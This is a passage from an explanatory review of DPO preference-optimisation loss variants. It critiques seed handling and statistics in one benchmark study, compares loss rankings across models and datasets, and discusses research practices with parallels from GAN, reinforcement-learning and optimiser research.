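The runs were also short, with only 150 updates (three epochs of 400 micro-batches, eight micro-batches per update) at a learning rate of 1e-6. At the start of training, all losses that depend only on DPO's gap have gradients in the same direction, and the Adam optimizer removes most of the difference in their size. Models trained with losses such as hinge, cDPO and DPO may not have had time to become different.

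Some of the variants' labels are also doubtful. The paper describes ODPO as online DPO, while the page for the framework, oxRL, describes it as DPO with an offset added to the margin. Readers interested in a particular variant can check its loss in the code.

### Runs that ignored their seeds

Changing the seed changes a training run only if the program passes it to the code that shuffles the data. OXRL used PyTorch's DistributedSampler without passing it the seed, so the sampler used its default seed of 0 and every run of a method saw the same examples in the same order. Nothing else in training was random, so DPO scored exactly 51.18 with each of three seeds.

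PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* documents the default, so this was an easily made mistake in OXRL, though Li calls it a hidden bug in PyTorch. The same page also warns that the program must call `set_epoch` at the start of each epoch, or the order will be the same in each one.

After correcting the code, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. The spreads in the table are sample standard deviations recalculated from the individual scores. The paper's figures are smaller (e.g. 0.61 for DPO) because it divides by the number of seeds instead of the number of seeds minus one.

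| Method | Original score, same for all seeds | Corrected average | Corrected spread | Average in the 20-loss table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 54.36 | 0.72 | |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 0.27 | 52.36 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 2.17 | 50.48 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 0.75 | 49.76 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 2.18 | 38.23 |

The original runs looked perfectly stable but provided only one independent result per method. For SimPO, that result was almost 5 points above the corrected average.

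It is unclear whether the 100 runs had the same problem. An appendix reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with byte-identical loss values across all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. Identical training should produce identical models, and the evaluation always took the most probable token. Those 12 losses should therefore have a spread of zero, but the smallest spread in the table is 0.60.

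The 20-loss table probably comes from runs with working seeds, and the remark about identical losses may be left over from an earlier set. SimPO's average of 38.2 in the table is close to the corrected 38.7 and far from the original 43.4, and DPO's 49.8 is also closer to its corrected score. But Li never reports repeating the 100 runs and describes only a small set of verification runs. Checking the released evaluation outputs could settle this.

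On the 3-billion-parameter model, the corrected runs with seed 42 gave exactly the same scores as before the correction, 16.45 for DPO and 6.90 for SimPO. A new data order should have changed at least one of these scores, as it did on the 1.5B model, so these may be the old runs relabeled. DPO's reported spread of 2.01 on the 3B model is just half the difference between two runs' scores.

Anyone planning a sweep can catch this problem in minutes by starting two short runs with different seeds and printing the first few training examples.

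### Whether the loss is worth "about 1 point"

The paper ranks design decisions by how much they change the score: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online versus offline training, and 1 for the loss function. The 1-point figure doesn't follow from the 20-loss table, where the losses differ from DPO by an average of 3.0 points and a median of 2.4.

It may come from the 1.2-point gap the paper reports between the best and worst of DPO, IPO and KTO on the 1.5B model. That figure predates the seed correction, and the gap in the corrected runs is 3.2 points.

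Part of the difference between losses is training noise, and we can estimate how much from the table. Excluding SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the other 18 losses have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Seed noise alone would produce about 1.1. Subtracting the seed variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from real differences between losses at these settings. An F-test, which compares the two variances, gives a p-value far below 0.001. This assumes that the five runs of each loss were independent.

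DPO ranks near the middle of these 18 losses, so some variants are probably better than DPO in this setup and others worse. Five seeds are too few to identify the better ones with confidence.

### The reversal at 7B and the answer format

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. GSM8K can be scored strictly, counting only answers in the expected format, or flexibly, by looking for a number elsewhere in the response. The scores are strict unless marked otherwise:

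| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranks last on the three smaller models and first on the largest, with the same unsuitable beta on all four. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. To see whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model both ways. The results differed by at most 1.6 points, so model size is the more likely cause.

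SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO is weak evidence that it is the better method. The 7B runs used two seeds per method, but the scores for SimPO and DPO don't vary between seeds, so each is effectively from a single run. Prompt noise alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.4 points if the scores aren't paired by prompt. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is far too large for prompt noise to explain.

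SimPO's lead over DPO also disappears under flexible scoring, where DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth out of five. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to exceptionally good formatting. But flexible scoring usually takes the last number in the response, so the model may instead have given the correct answer in the right format and then kept writing.

The format matters even more on the 3B model. The starting model scores 10.7% under strict scoring but 62.9% under flexible scoring. Flexible accuracy fell to 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO, even though strict scoring makes SFT and DPO look helpful. Formatting must also account for some of the apparent effect of model size, because the 3B model could solve far more problems than its strict score reflects.

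Five methods used to train the 1.5B model, including one form of online reinforcement learning, differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. The standard error of a single MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the MATH ranking can't be distinguished from noise. The trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5% across three general reasoning tests, compared with 59.3% for the starting model.

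Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the kind of task used in training. The results on general tests also fit a simpler explanation: 150 small updates on grade-school math hardly changed the model's other abilities, so scores on those tests would differ little whichever loss was used.

### "No gain was shown" and "there is no gain"

Colas and colleagues stress that a non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms perform equally well. Showing that requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they will treat as negligible, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the procedure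 finds no difference where none exists.

If the threshold is 2 points, the eight variants that scored below DPO in the 20-loss table all have an upper 95% bound below it, which is evidence against a gain of that size at these settings. A 2-point gain remains possible for the 11 variants that scored above DPO. Even Hinge, the closest to DPO at only 0.1 points higher, has an interval from −2.7 to +2.9.

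No variant could have passed the full equivalence test, because DPO's average has a standard error of 1.0 point, which with five seeds is enough by itself to push the interval past 2 points. The experiment didn't show an untuned variant beating DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5B model, but that doesn't establish that the variants offer no advantage. The advice to use plain DPO may still be sensible, since a new method should be shown to be better before it replaces an established one.

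The same 100 runs could have detected smaller differences if they had covered fewer losses. With four losses and 25 seeds each, the detectable difference would have been about 1.8 points before correction. Even with all 20 losses, giving DPO more of the seeds would have helped, because every comparison includes DPO. Using 24 seeds for DPO and four for each other loss would have cut the standard errors of those comparisons by about 15%.

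### Seeds and prompts for a two-point claim

To show that one trained model beats another by 2 points, researchers need one run of each and a large test set. If the models disagree on about 20% of the questions, as in the paired example, researchers need about 3,900 questions for 80% power, which is about three times as many as GSM8K's test set has.

A claim about the loss also needs enough seeds. The standard error of the difference is then

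$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread across seeds and $\omega$ measures how much the gap between the methods varies from prompt to prompt. More prompts can't replace seeds, because they leave the noise shared by all of a run's answers untouched. For 80% power at 2 points, the standard error has to be about 0.7.

The table gives the seeds needed per method at a threshold of 0.05. It assumes that prompts range evenly from impossible to certain and that the two methods find nearly the same ones hard (a correlation of 0.9):

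| Prompts | Seeds if the spread is 0.5 | Seeds if the spread is 1.4 | Seeds if the spread is 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 3 | 14 | 36 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 3 | 12 | 28 |
| 5,000 (MATH) | 3 | 10 | 23 |

The spread across seeds matters far more than the number of prompts, so it is worth measuring before choosing the number of seeds. Colas and colleagues show that an unlucky estimate from a pilot of only five runs could lead researchers to plan 7 seeds per method when they need 17, and they recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

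Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce noise if a data order that suits one also suits the other. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) paired runs this way over five seeds and found that DPO improved on SFT by 0.089 on one of its scores, with a spread of only 0.010 in the improvement. But pairing isn't guaranteed to help, since in the three corrected runs of the 1.5B model, the worst seed for DPO was the best for SimPO.

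Li reports about 20 minutes per run for a 1.5B model and a price of $3 per GPU-hour. At those rates, testing one variant with 28 seeds for each of two losses would take about 19 GPU-hours and cost less than $60. A 7B run with LoRA takes about 6 hours, so the same test would cost about $1,000. Testing 19 variants with a Bonferroni correction takes almost twice as many seeds per loss.

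## Whether a ranking carries over to other models and tasks

A published ranking helps another team only if it holds for that team's starting model, data and task. Several rankings have changed within individual studies. SimPO went from last to first when Li switched to a 7-billion-parameter model. Spangher and colleagues found that IPO was the best preference loss for summaries but mediocre for helpfulness, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the top-ranked method varied by model.

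### The same losses on four starting models

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, followed the SimPO training setup for DPO and eight variants but measured something else. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests with checkable answers. One of the six, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit. The table gives the average over all six tests, then IFEval alone for the Llama models:

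| Loss | Mistral Base | Llama 3 Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct | IFEval, Llama 3 Base | IFEval, Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 | 34.3 | 48.9 |
| R-DPO | 26.0 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 50.9 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 35.3 | 50.4 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
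| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 48.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 26.4 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 32.4 | 50.6 |
| RRHF | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 51.3 |

SimPO, which won all four of these setups on AlpacaEval 2, never places higher than third. ORPO ranks first on Mistral Base and last on Mistral Instruct. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average on both Base models, but in their table it ranks fourth on Llama 3 Base, behind SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO.

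The Llama 3 Base and Instruct rankings are almost opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.86 (−1 would be a complete reversal). Someone who picked SLiC-HF or KTO from the Base results would have chosen one of the worst losses for the Instruct model. The rankings in the two Base columns are fairly similar (0.64), even though the models come from different families. These correlations are rough because there are only nine losses and the gaps between them are small, but they suggest that whether the starting model is Base or Instruct affects the ranking more than its family does.

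Most of the Llama reversal comes from IFEval. SLiC-HF, KTO and ORPO all finish between 40 and 43 on that test, whether the model starts at 29.0 or at 50.7, so the weaker model gains a lot and the stronger one loses a lot. These training objectives may pull the model toward the level of the training data wherever it starts, though the Mistral scores don't show the same pattern. Without IFEval, IPO would lead on Llama 3 Base and SLiC-HF on Llama 3 Instruct, and the nine Instruct averages would lie within about a point of each other.

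On the Instruct models, the ranking shows which loss harms performance least. RRHF improved the Llama 3 Instruct average by 0.1 points, and no other loss improved either Instruct model.

### Math steps and personalized reviews

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) tested DPO on a very different kind of preference data. They split the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set into single steps, used each correct step as the chosen response, and made the rejected response by randomly replacing the digits in that step. For example, "48/2 = 24 clips" might become "32/4 = 19 clips". They trained Falcon2-11B on these pairs after SFT, when it scored 55.43% on GSM8K.

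DPO reached 58.91%. The table shows how far below DPO each variant scored, with two p-values for each gap. One treats the scores as independent, and the other assumes a paired comparison in which the two models disagree on 20% of the 1,319 questions, about the rate in the earlier invented example.

| Loss | GSM8K | Points behind DPO | p, independent | p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 56.40 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
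| ORPO | 55.42 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| KTO | 54.59 | 4.3 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

So prompt noise could plausibly explain IPO's deficit but probably not KTO's. Training noise is a bigger concern, because the scores appear to come from one run per loss. Li trained a much smaller model with DPO and measured a spread of 2.3 points across seeds on the same benchmark. If Falcon2 varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of more than 3 points, and training noise could easily explain even KTO's deficit. An appendix also lists a score of 58.30 for what appears to be the same DPO setup.

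Lahlou and colleagues chose DPO's optimizer, warm-up, learning rate, number of epochs and beta, but for IPO and KTO they reused DPO's learning rate and single epoch and searched only beta, although they write that they tuned each method extensively. They did all of this tuning on the GSM8K test set, which inflates the best scores.

ORPO's best run used the lowest learning rate tested, 1e-8, and the lowest lambda, 0.001. A learning rate that small barely changes a model, and ORPO's score of 55.42 corresponds to the same number of correct answers as the SFT model's 55.43. No ORPO setting tested improved on SFT, but the search covered only three learning rates (1e-8, 8e-8 and 8e-6), with a hundredfold gap between the last two.

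For personalized text, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared five losses before settling on one for their main experiments. The task was to write product reviews as a particular Amazon customer would. They scored the output by ROUGE-1, the overlap in words with the review that the customer had actually written:

| Loss | Movies and TV | CDs and vinyl |
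|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.371 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.354 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| IPO | 0.252 | 0.161 |

On ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference text, KTO was ahead of DPO by 0.002 and 0.001. Jin and colleagues fairly conclude that the variants give no consistent improvement. Their table is much weaker evidence that IPO is worse than DPO, because they list no settings for the variants and IPO has matched DPO elsewhere when researchers tuned its beta over a wide enough range.

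### The comparisons side by side

The next table lists the studies whose main purpose was not to introduce a new loss. It shows DPO's rank among all the preference losses in each study, on the measure listed.

| Study | Starting model | Preference data | Tuning | Measure | Top method | DPO's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | None, shared settings | MT-Bench | DPO | 1st of 4 |
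| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2 11B after SFT | GSM8K steps, corrupted digits | Most for DPO | GSM8K | DPO | 1st of 4 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium | SafeRLHF | 24 loss settings for SimPO, 5 for DPO | Reward-model win rate | SimPO | 3rd of 3 |
| *Tulu 3* | Early Tulu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 6 runs for length-normalized DPO, 1 for DPO | Benchmark average | Length-normalized DPO | 2nd of 3 |
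| Liu and colleagues | Mistral and Llama 3 Base | UltraFeedback | Not stated | Open LLM Leaderboard | ORPO; SLiC-HF | 4th and 7th of 9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral and Llama 3 Instruct | Models' own responses | Not stated | Open LLM Leaderboard | DPO and R-DPO; RRHF | Joint 1st and joint 4th of 9 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Summaries; helpfulness (online) | About 27 runs each | Judge win rate | IPO; DPO | 2nd and 1st of 7 |
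| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B; Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | At least 6 betas each | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | DPO; ORPO (converted) | 1st and 4th of 8 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Own GSM8K answers | None, defaults | GSM8K | ORPO | 12th of 20 |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Amazon reviews | Not stated | ROUGE-1 | DPO | 1st of 5 |

Counting each model or task separately gives 14 rankings. DPO is first or joint first in six of them. ORPO is first in three, and no other variant leads more than one outright. But ORPO's three wins are hard to combine, because one used the converted form without an SFT term, another came from a short run in which SFT alone did better, and the Mistral Base win depends largely on IFEval.

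The count is somewhat biased toward DPO because every study includes it, while most variants appear in only a few. Jin and colleagues also ran their comparison to choose a loss for their later experiments, which they built around DPO. Other study design choices put DPO at a disadvantage, such as running it only once in *Tulu 3*.

In the studies that properly swept hyperparameters for every loss (Ahrabian et al., Spangher et al. and Gorbatovski et al.), the best variant led DPO by at most 4 points on the measure listed. Most of the very large deficits come from studies that used default settings or didn't state their settings. The clearest case is SimPO's collapse in Li's study, which used a beta of 0.1 and three epochs. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which proposes a variant called SamPO, warns that SimPO breaks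 down with exactly that combination.

The studies therefore agree very little on which variant is best, and somewhat more that DPO is competitive. For choosing a variant from published results, a study that matches the reader's kind of starting model and kind of measure is a better guide than a larger study that doesn't.

### What model developers chose

Developers who release a model have a reason to pick whatever works, but they rarely publish enough to show that the loss was responsible.

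*Tulu 3* has one of the few comparisons with numbers. Length-normalized DPO was the only method to beat the SFT model, so Lambert and colleagues adopted it. Their best run scored 57.3 after one epoch, while the same settings scored 53.4 after three. The only plain DPO run scored 55.2, also after three epochs. It did as well as or better than three of the four length-normalized runs with the same learning rate and number of epochs. They didn't run plain DPO for one epoch, so the results support their choice of configuration but don't show that length normalization improved it.

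Hugging Face used the pointwise loss APO-Zero for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the company's training guide, reports that this stage added 15 to 20 points over SFT on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. This gain is from preference training as a whole, and DPO might have achieved much of it too. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that APO-Zero trailed DPO by only 1 point on Llama 3.2 3B, so choosing it over DPO is unlikely to lower performance much at SmolLM3's size.

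Some recent recipes leave out offline preference training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open 106-billion-parameter model with SFT followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. The last stage, RLHF, raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6 to 53.0. The paper lists no stage of offline preference training, so there was no DPO variant to choose. One recipe doesn't establish a trend, but a team may have better options than any of the losses in the table.

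### Changing the data instead of the loss

Interconnects, a newsletter by Nathan Lambert, summarizes the 2024 study *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which Lambert co-wrote with Ivison and others. Lambert's reading of it is that algorithmic variants normally differ less than popular preference datasets do. Four studies changed both, which allows a rough check. All gains are in points:

| Study and measure | Change of data | Gain | Change from DPO | Gain |
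|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, benchmark average | HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback | 2.9 | To PPO (reinforcement learning) | 1.2 |
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 on Llama 3 Instruct | Better model to rank the responses | 7.9 | To SimPO | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Lahlou and colleagues, GSM8K | Rejected steps from corrupted digits, not from Gemma 2B | 5.2 | To IPO, the best variant | −2.5 |
| *Tulu 3*, benchmark average at 8B | UltraFeedback to a mix of sources | 1.8 | To length-normalized DPO | 2.1 |

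Better data improved results more than a new loss did in three of the four comparisons. The exception is *Tulu 3*, which gave the new loss six runs and DPO one. Its gain from the data mix also grew to 3.3 points in the 70B model.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of data alone in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They trained eight SFT models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on five public preference datasets, kept the training settings fixed, and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst dataset ranged from 1.9 points for Instella-3B to 5.2 for SmolLM3. The Tulu 3 preference data ranked first on all eight models, and no loss has been that consistent across models.

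Part of the Tulu data's advantage may be size, since it has roughly 270,000 pairs and UltraFeedback has about 64,000. But Djuhera and colleagues filtered and combined the five datasets into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the Tulu data and beat it on every model, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. There was a lot to filter, since in four of the five datasets an independent reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80% of pairs. UltraMix's gain is probably a little inflated, because the researchers added examples after seeing which of the same benchmarks its first version did poorly on.

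Pair selection can matter even when the prompts stay the same. Jin and colleagues first paired the customer's own text with a random sample from the model. Replacing these pairs with selected pairs of model samples raised DPO's ROUGE-1 score on book reviews from 0.332 to 0.386. That gain was larger than the gap between DPO and any variant except IPO in their comparison of losses. But they selected the pairs by ROUGE, so they were fitting the training data directly to the measure they reported.

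Other changes to the data have very little effect. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, the average score varied by at most 0.7 points across five models used to label the pairs. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing the same prompts made no real difference.

Comparisons of datasets also need hyperparameter tuning. For the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues tried two data mixes at several learning rates. The older mix led by 1.6 points at 5e-7, but the newer one led by 3.2 at 2e-7. A fixed learning rate, as in the UltraMix study, could therefore favor one dataset, just as a fixed beta favors one loss.

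### Choosing a loss

Plain DPO is enough for a team that has preference pairs, an SFT model and no particular problem to solve. The team should first tune the learning rate, beta and number of epochs, with one epoch among the options, and then experiment with the data. It should include a variant in the sweep if that variant won in a setup close to its own, and give it as many runs as DPO.

Some needs justify a variant whatever its average score:

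- **Unpaired labels.** If the data consists of thumbs up and thumbs down on separate answers, KTO can use all of it and DPO can't. With data that already comes in pairs, splitting them up for KTO has no clear benefit.
- **Memory.** Before switching to SimPO or ORPO to save memory, it is worth storing the reference log-probabilities in advance and processing the chosen and rejected responses separately. Lambert and colleagues did both, which reduced peak memory and left the training losses nearly identical. A reference-free loss is more useful when the responses change during training, because new ones would need new reference scores.
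- **Response length.** If DPO makes answers too long, length-normalized DPO is the smallest change, and SimPO and R-DPO are alternatives. Normalization is most likely to help if the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and beta needs retuning after the change.

ORPO's one-stage training is mainly useful to a team that starts from a pretrained model and has little compute.

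## What the number of variants says about research practice

The number of DPO variants depends on what counts as one, and training software gives a narrow count. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, which follows an early version of Hugging Face's TRL training library, offers four losses: DPO, IPO, a hinge loss and a paired form of KTO. *DPO Trainer*, TRL's documentation page for DPO around version 1.10, lists 15, including DPO itself and plain SFT, which leaves 13 alternatives. That count is too low because the list omits ORPO and KTO and includes only the length normalization from SimPO.

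It is safe to say that DPO has dozens of variants. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a much broader count. Its taxonomy of DPO research covers about 168 works (numbers 42 to 209 in the reference list), but many of them change the data or the training procedure instead of the loss. Li tested 20 losses and dates 19 of them to 2024, apparently by formal publication, since IPO first appeared in October 2023. New variants were still appearing in February 2026, when *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) came out.

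### How many claims could lead to few confirmed gains

Zhao and colleagues write that every variant they reviewed was claimed to outperform DPO. This is slightly overstated, because IPO was introduced with only toy experiments. Still, the controlled studies confirm far fewer gains than the original papers report. Several research habits could produce this pattern even if most variants were no better than DPO.

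One possible explanation for the number of variants is that a new loss is easy to write and inexpensive to test. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a researcher only has to replace one function, `compute_loss`, because the new trainer inherits data preparation, logging and checkpointing. Li estimates that about 240 training runs cost $705. By contrast, the 651 GPU-days that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for their tuned comparison would cost about $47,000 at the same hourly price. These costs are well documented, but it is only an inference that they explain the number of variants, based on the idea that researchers will naturally run more of the experiments they can afford.

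Researchers also reinvent components. Zhao and colleagues point out that ORPO already used the length normalization that SimPO later became known for, and that researchers had overlooked the connection.

Direct evidence of copied baselines is limited to individual cases. Li and colleagues compared InSPO with baseline models released by the SimPO project. They trained InSPO in a different framework and for more epochs, but the caption of their main table describes the training configurations as identical. Their six DPO scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, even though the two papers state different sampling temperatures. Besides the released models, they probably reused the earlier scores or saved answers. Reusing released models saves compute and makes the baseline easy to check, but the baseline then has only the tuning another team did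 in 2024.

Some papers also reuse the same experimental setup. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares its method with RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO, the same eight baselines that Meng and colleagues used. Li and colleagues used those eight plus SimPO, and the same three chat benchmarks. A shared setup makes papers easier to compare, but if every team keeps the ideas that score well on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the field as a whole is tuning on its test set. This is plausible but unproven. It could be tested by scoring the released models on new prompts of the same kind, where any leads that came from such tuning should shrink.

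Single runs are common too. The main InSPO table gives one value for each method and benchmark, with no error bars. Five of its ten gains in length-controlled win rate are between −0.1 and 0.6 points, which is well within the noise. The other five range from 1.8 to 8.5 points.

The suspicion that failed variants go unpublished has the least evidence behind it. To see how much it could matter, suppose that 20 teams each invent a loss exactly as good as DPO and compare one run of it with one run of DPO on AlpacaEval 2. With the standard error of 2.4 points estimated earlier for such a comparison, about ten teams will see a gain, and those gains will average 1.9 points. If only those teams publish, the literature will contain about ten reported improvements and no failures.

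It is hard to know how many failed variants researchers have abandoned. Negative results often appear in papers whose own method won, as when Meng and colleagues found that most earlier variants didn't beat DPO. But researchers can publish null results too, as Li did in a large study where no variant significantly beat DPO.

### The same pattern in other fields

Image generation had a similar wave of new losses. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four datasets, using nearly the same network architecture throughout. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each loss on each dataset, then retrained the best setting with 50 seeds. This took almost seven GPU-years.

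They concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found no evidence that any consistently beats the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. Their results are less even than this suggests. The table shows the average Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, for three of the losses (lower is better):

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
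|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

WGAN scores better than the original loss on all four datasets, and on three of them the gap is larger than the spread between seeds. However, good settings for the original loss carried over from one dataset to another more reliably than good settings for WGAN did. Here too, the method with the best attainable score can differ from the one with the best expected score.

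In reinforcement learning, code differences were often the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm with the same hyperparameters on a simulated running robot and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. They also ran TRPO ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five, which differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues note that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer.

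*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes a study that traced most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, to details of the code. Similarly, correcting the IPO code in Hugging Face's comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO changed the ranking.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar items, such as two photos of the same product, close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) found that papers on new losses had also changed the network, the image processing or the optimizer, and had tuned on the test set. In a fair comparison, the new losses were only slightly better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better.

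Musgrave et al. add that if a gain doesn't exist, the paper's explanation of it must also be wrong. Raheja and Pochhi ask in their January 2026 survey why SimPO outperforms DPO, but the two performed nearly equally in the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, so there may be little to explain.

The most recent of these cases concerns optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them for pretraining language models. Fair tuning removed most of the claimed speedups over the standard AdamW. The best alternatives still trained faster, but their speedup shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings also changed during training, so a comparison that stopped early could rank the wrong optimizer first.

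### Where the parallel is weak

Li compares the finding that no variant significantly beat DPO to the GAN study by Lucic and colleagues. But Lucic and colleagues tuned every loss and found that the published settings often did poorly, while Li ran the DPO variants without tuning. The sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues is a better match for the GAN study, and they found that the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss did matter on the larger Llama model.

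Pretraining researchers largely agree that a good optimizer reaches a low loss quickly, but preference training has no comparable measure. The ranking of DPO variants changes with the judge, the adjustment for length and whether the task is chat or math, so a variant can have a real advantage on one measure and none on another. Competing GAN losses also need the same training data, whereas KTO can use data that DPO can't.

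The earlier cases show that weak baselines, differences in code and too few random seeds can make a whole field appear to progress when it hasn't. This makes it more likely that the reported gains of DPO variants have the same causes, but each variant still needs its own fair test.

### What the variants have contributed

Average benchmark scores are the wrong test for some variants. KTO and the reference-free losses meet practical needs. IPO's main contribution is a proof about DPO, and the proof holds whether or not IPO makes a better chat model.

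Other variants target a specific failure. Training with DPO's loss can make the chosen response less likely, and Liu and colleagues describe how DPOP adds a penalty to prevent this. The most relevant test of DPOP is whether the penalty keeps the chosen response likely without making the model's answers worse.

Robustness to poor settings is also a real gain. The runs by Ahrabian and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that SimPO is more robust than DPO in this way, and a team that can do only a few runs has good reason to care about that.

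Some ideas have spread beyond the papers that introduced them. The clearest case is length normalization, which is now a standard option in TRL. TRL can also combine losses, and its documentation gives a recipe called mixed preference optimization that adds DPO (weighted 0.8), the BCO variant (0.2) and SFT (1). Adding a loss to a library makes it easier for other people to test, but doesn't show that the loss is better.

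Small improvements can also add up. Zhao and colleagues combined components of earlier DPO variants. They modeled their work on Rainbow, a 2018 reinforcement learning method that combined several separate improvements to the DQN algorithm and is still used as a benchmark. Without the earlier DPO variants, they would have had far fewer components to combine.

### Losses designed by language models

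Language models can now propose preference losses too, as in DiscoPOP (2024), which used them to search for new ones. According to Hugging Face, models trained with the resulting loss outperformed those trained with other losses at writing positive movie reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering AlpacaEval 2 prompts. TRL includes the loss among its 15 options. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tested it, so their studies can't confirm the advantage.

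Automated search makes selection effects larger. Suppose a program tries 100 equally good losses, with one training run each and a standard deviation of 1.4 points between seeds. The highest-scoring one will look about 3.5 points better than it is.

Confirming the winner doesn't have to take more compute as the search grows, because only the winner has to be retested against DPO. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 2-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 at this level of noise takes about 14 new seeds for each. The retest should use different prompts from the search. A program can also record every loss it tried, including the failures. Publishing that record, which human researchers rarely do, would let readers correct for the number of attempts.

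### A checklist for reviewers

Few papers will pass every check below. A failed check matters most when it favors the new method.

| Check | Earlier failure that it addresses |
|---|---|
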